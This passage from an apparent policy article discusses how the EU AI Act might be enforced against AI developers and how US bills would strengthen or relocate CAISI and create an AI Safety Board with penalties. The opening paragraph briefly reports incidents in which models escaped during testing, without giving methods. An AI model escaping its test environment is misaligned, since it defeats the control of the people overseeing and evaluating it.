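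A formal case could also fail on legal grounds. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If those lawyers are right, the office has strong powers over models on the European market but little power over the tests in which these models escaped, and better engineers could not make up for that gap in the law.

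The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but did not fine the company until December 2025. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, a fine might come around the end of 2028.

But a case can have effects long before it ends. Christoph argues that some platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and opening cases. AI developers may react similarly, especially since a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size.

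### Proposed American remedies

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would make CAISI's duties harder to drop, but it would mainly preserve what CAISI already does. Companies could still refuse to cooperate, and officials could still ignore the results.

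Writing duties into law also gives limited protection against political pressure. Such a law would not have kept Burns in the job unless it also restricted the director's removal, and reports could still go unpublished unless it required their publication. The bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment, conceding that the right number was not yet clear.

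Some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of NIST. H.R. 9363 would only order a study of the move, including the option of making CAISI a separate agency within the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act draft would move it elsewhere in the department. Leaving NIST makes sense if CAISI becomes something like a regulator, since NIST is a measurement agency whose work depends largely on voluntary cooperation from industry. But moving CAISI within the department would not by itself give it more influence. CAISI was already in the department that issued the June order, yet it was not part of the first discussions.

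Members of the House Science Committee have also discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War departments. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has secure facilities and supercomputers, but it also leads the Genesis Mission, so it has its own reasons to promote AI. The War Department knows a lot about military uses, but it is a large customer for AI and might publish even less. The State Department's experience with diplomacy would help with international agreements, but less with testing models. Any move would also distract the staff for months.

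The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI real authority by letting it license private auditors. Developers could no longer avoid outside scrutiny altogether, and CAISI could influence every audit by setting the licence conditions, though developers could still ignore the auditors' advice. CAISI's independence would also become more important, because a White House that controlled CAISI could threaten an auditor that reported bad news about a favoured company.

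A Senate bill would go further. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year would cost up to $91 million, far less than the maximum EU fine for a company like Alphabet. Still, the penalties would give companies a reason to cooperate, which neither CAISI nor AISI can offer. The board would need specialists to recognise violations.

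None of this would necessarily have changed the decisions of June 2026, because the officials who made them could still have left CAISI out. Congress could require officials to get a written assessment from CAISI before they restrict a model, and to explain any disagreement with it to the relevant committees, in secret if necessary. In an emergency, the assessment could follow the restriction within days. Elected leaders would keep the final say, as they should, because blocking a model also involves questions of diplomacy and trade that testers can't settle.

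In early December 2026, CAISI still had no basis in law. H.R. 9363 had passed the committee in June but had not been enacted. Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published the Great American AI Act only as a discussion draft, and Transformer judged that its plan to override many state AI laws left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

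Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects Congress to do little for long periods and then act quickly when an incident frightens people. The attack on Hugging Face was frightening enough to prompt questions at a House hearing, but five months later Congress had not passed a law to strengthen CAISI.
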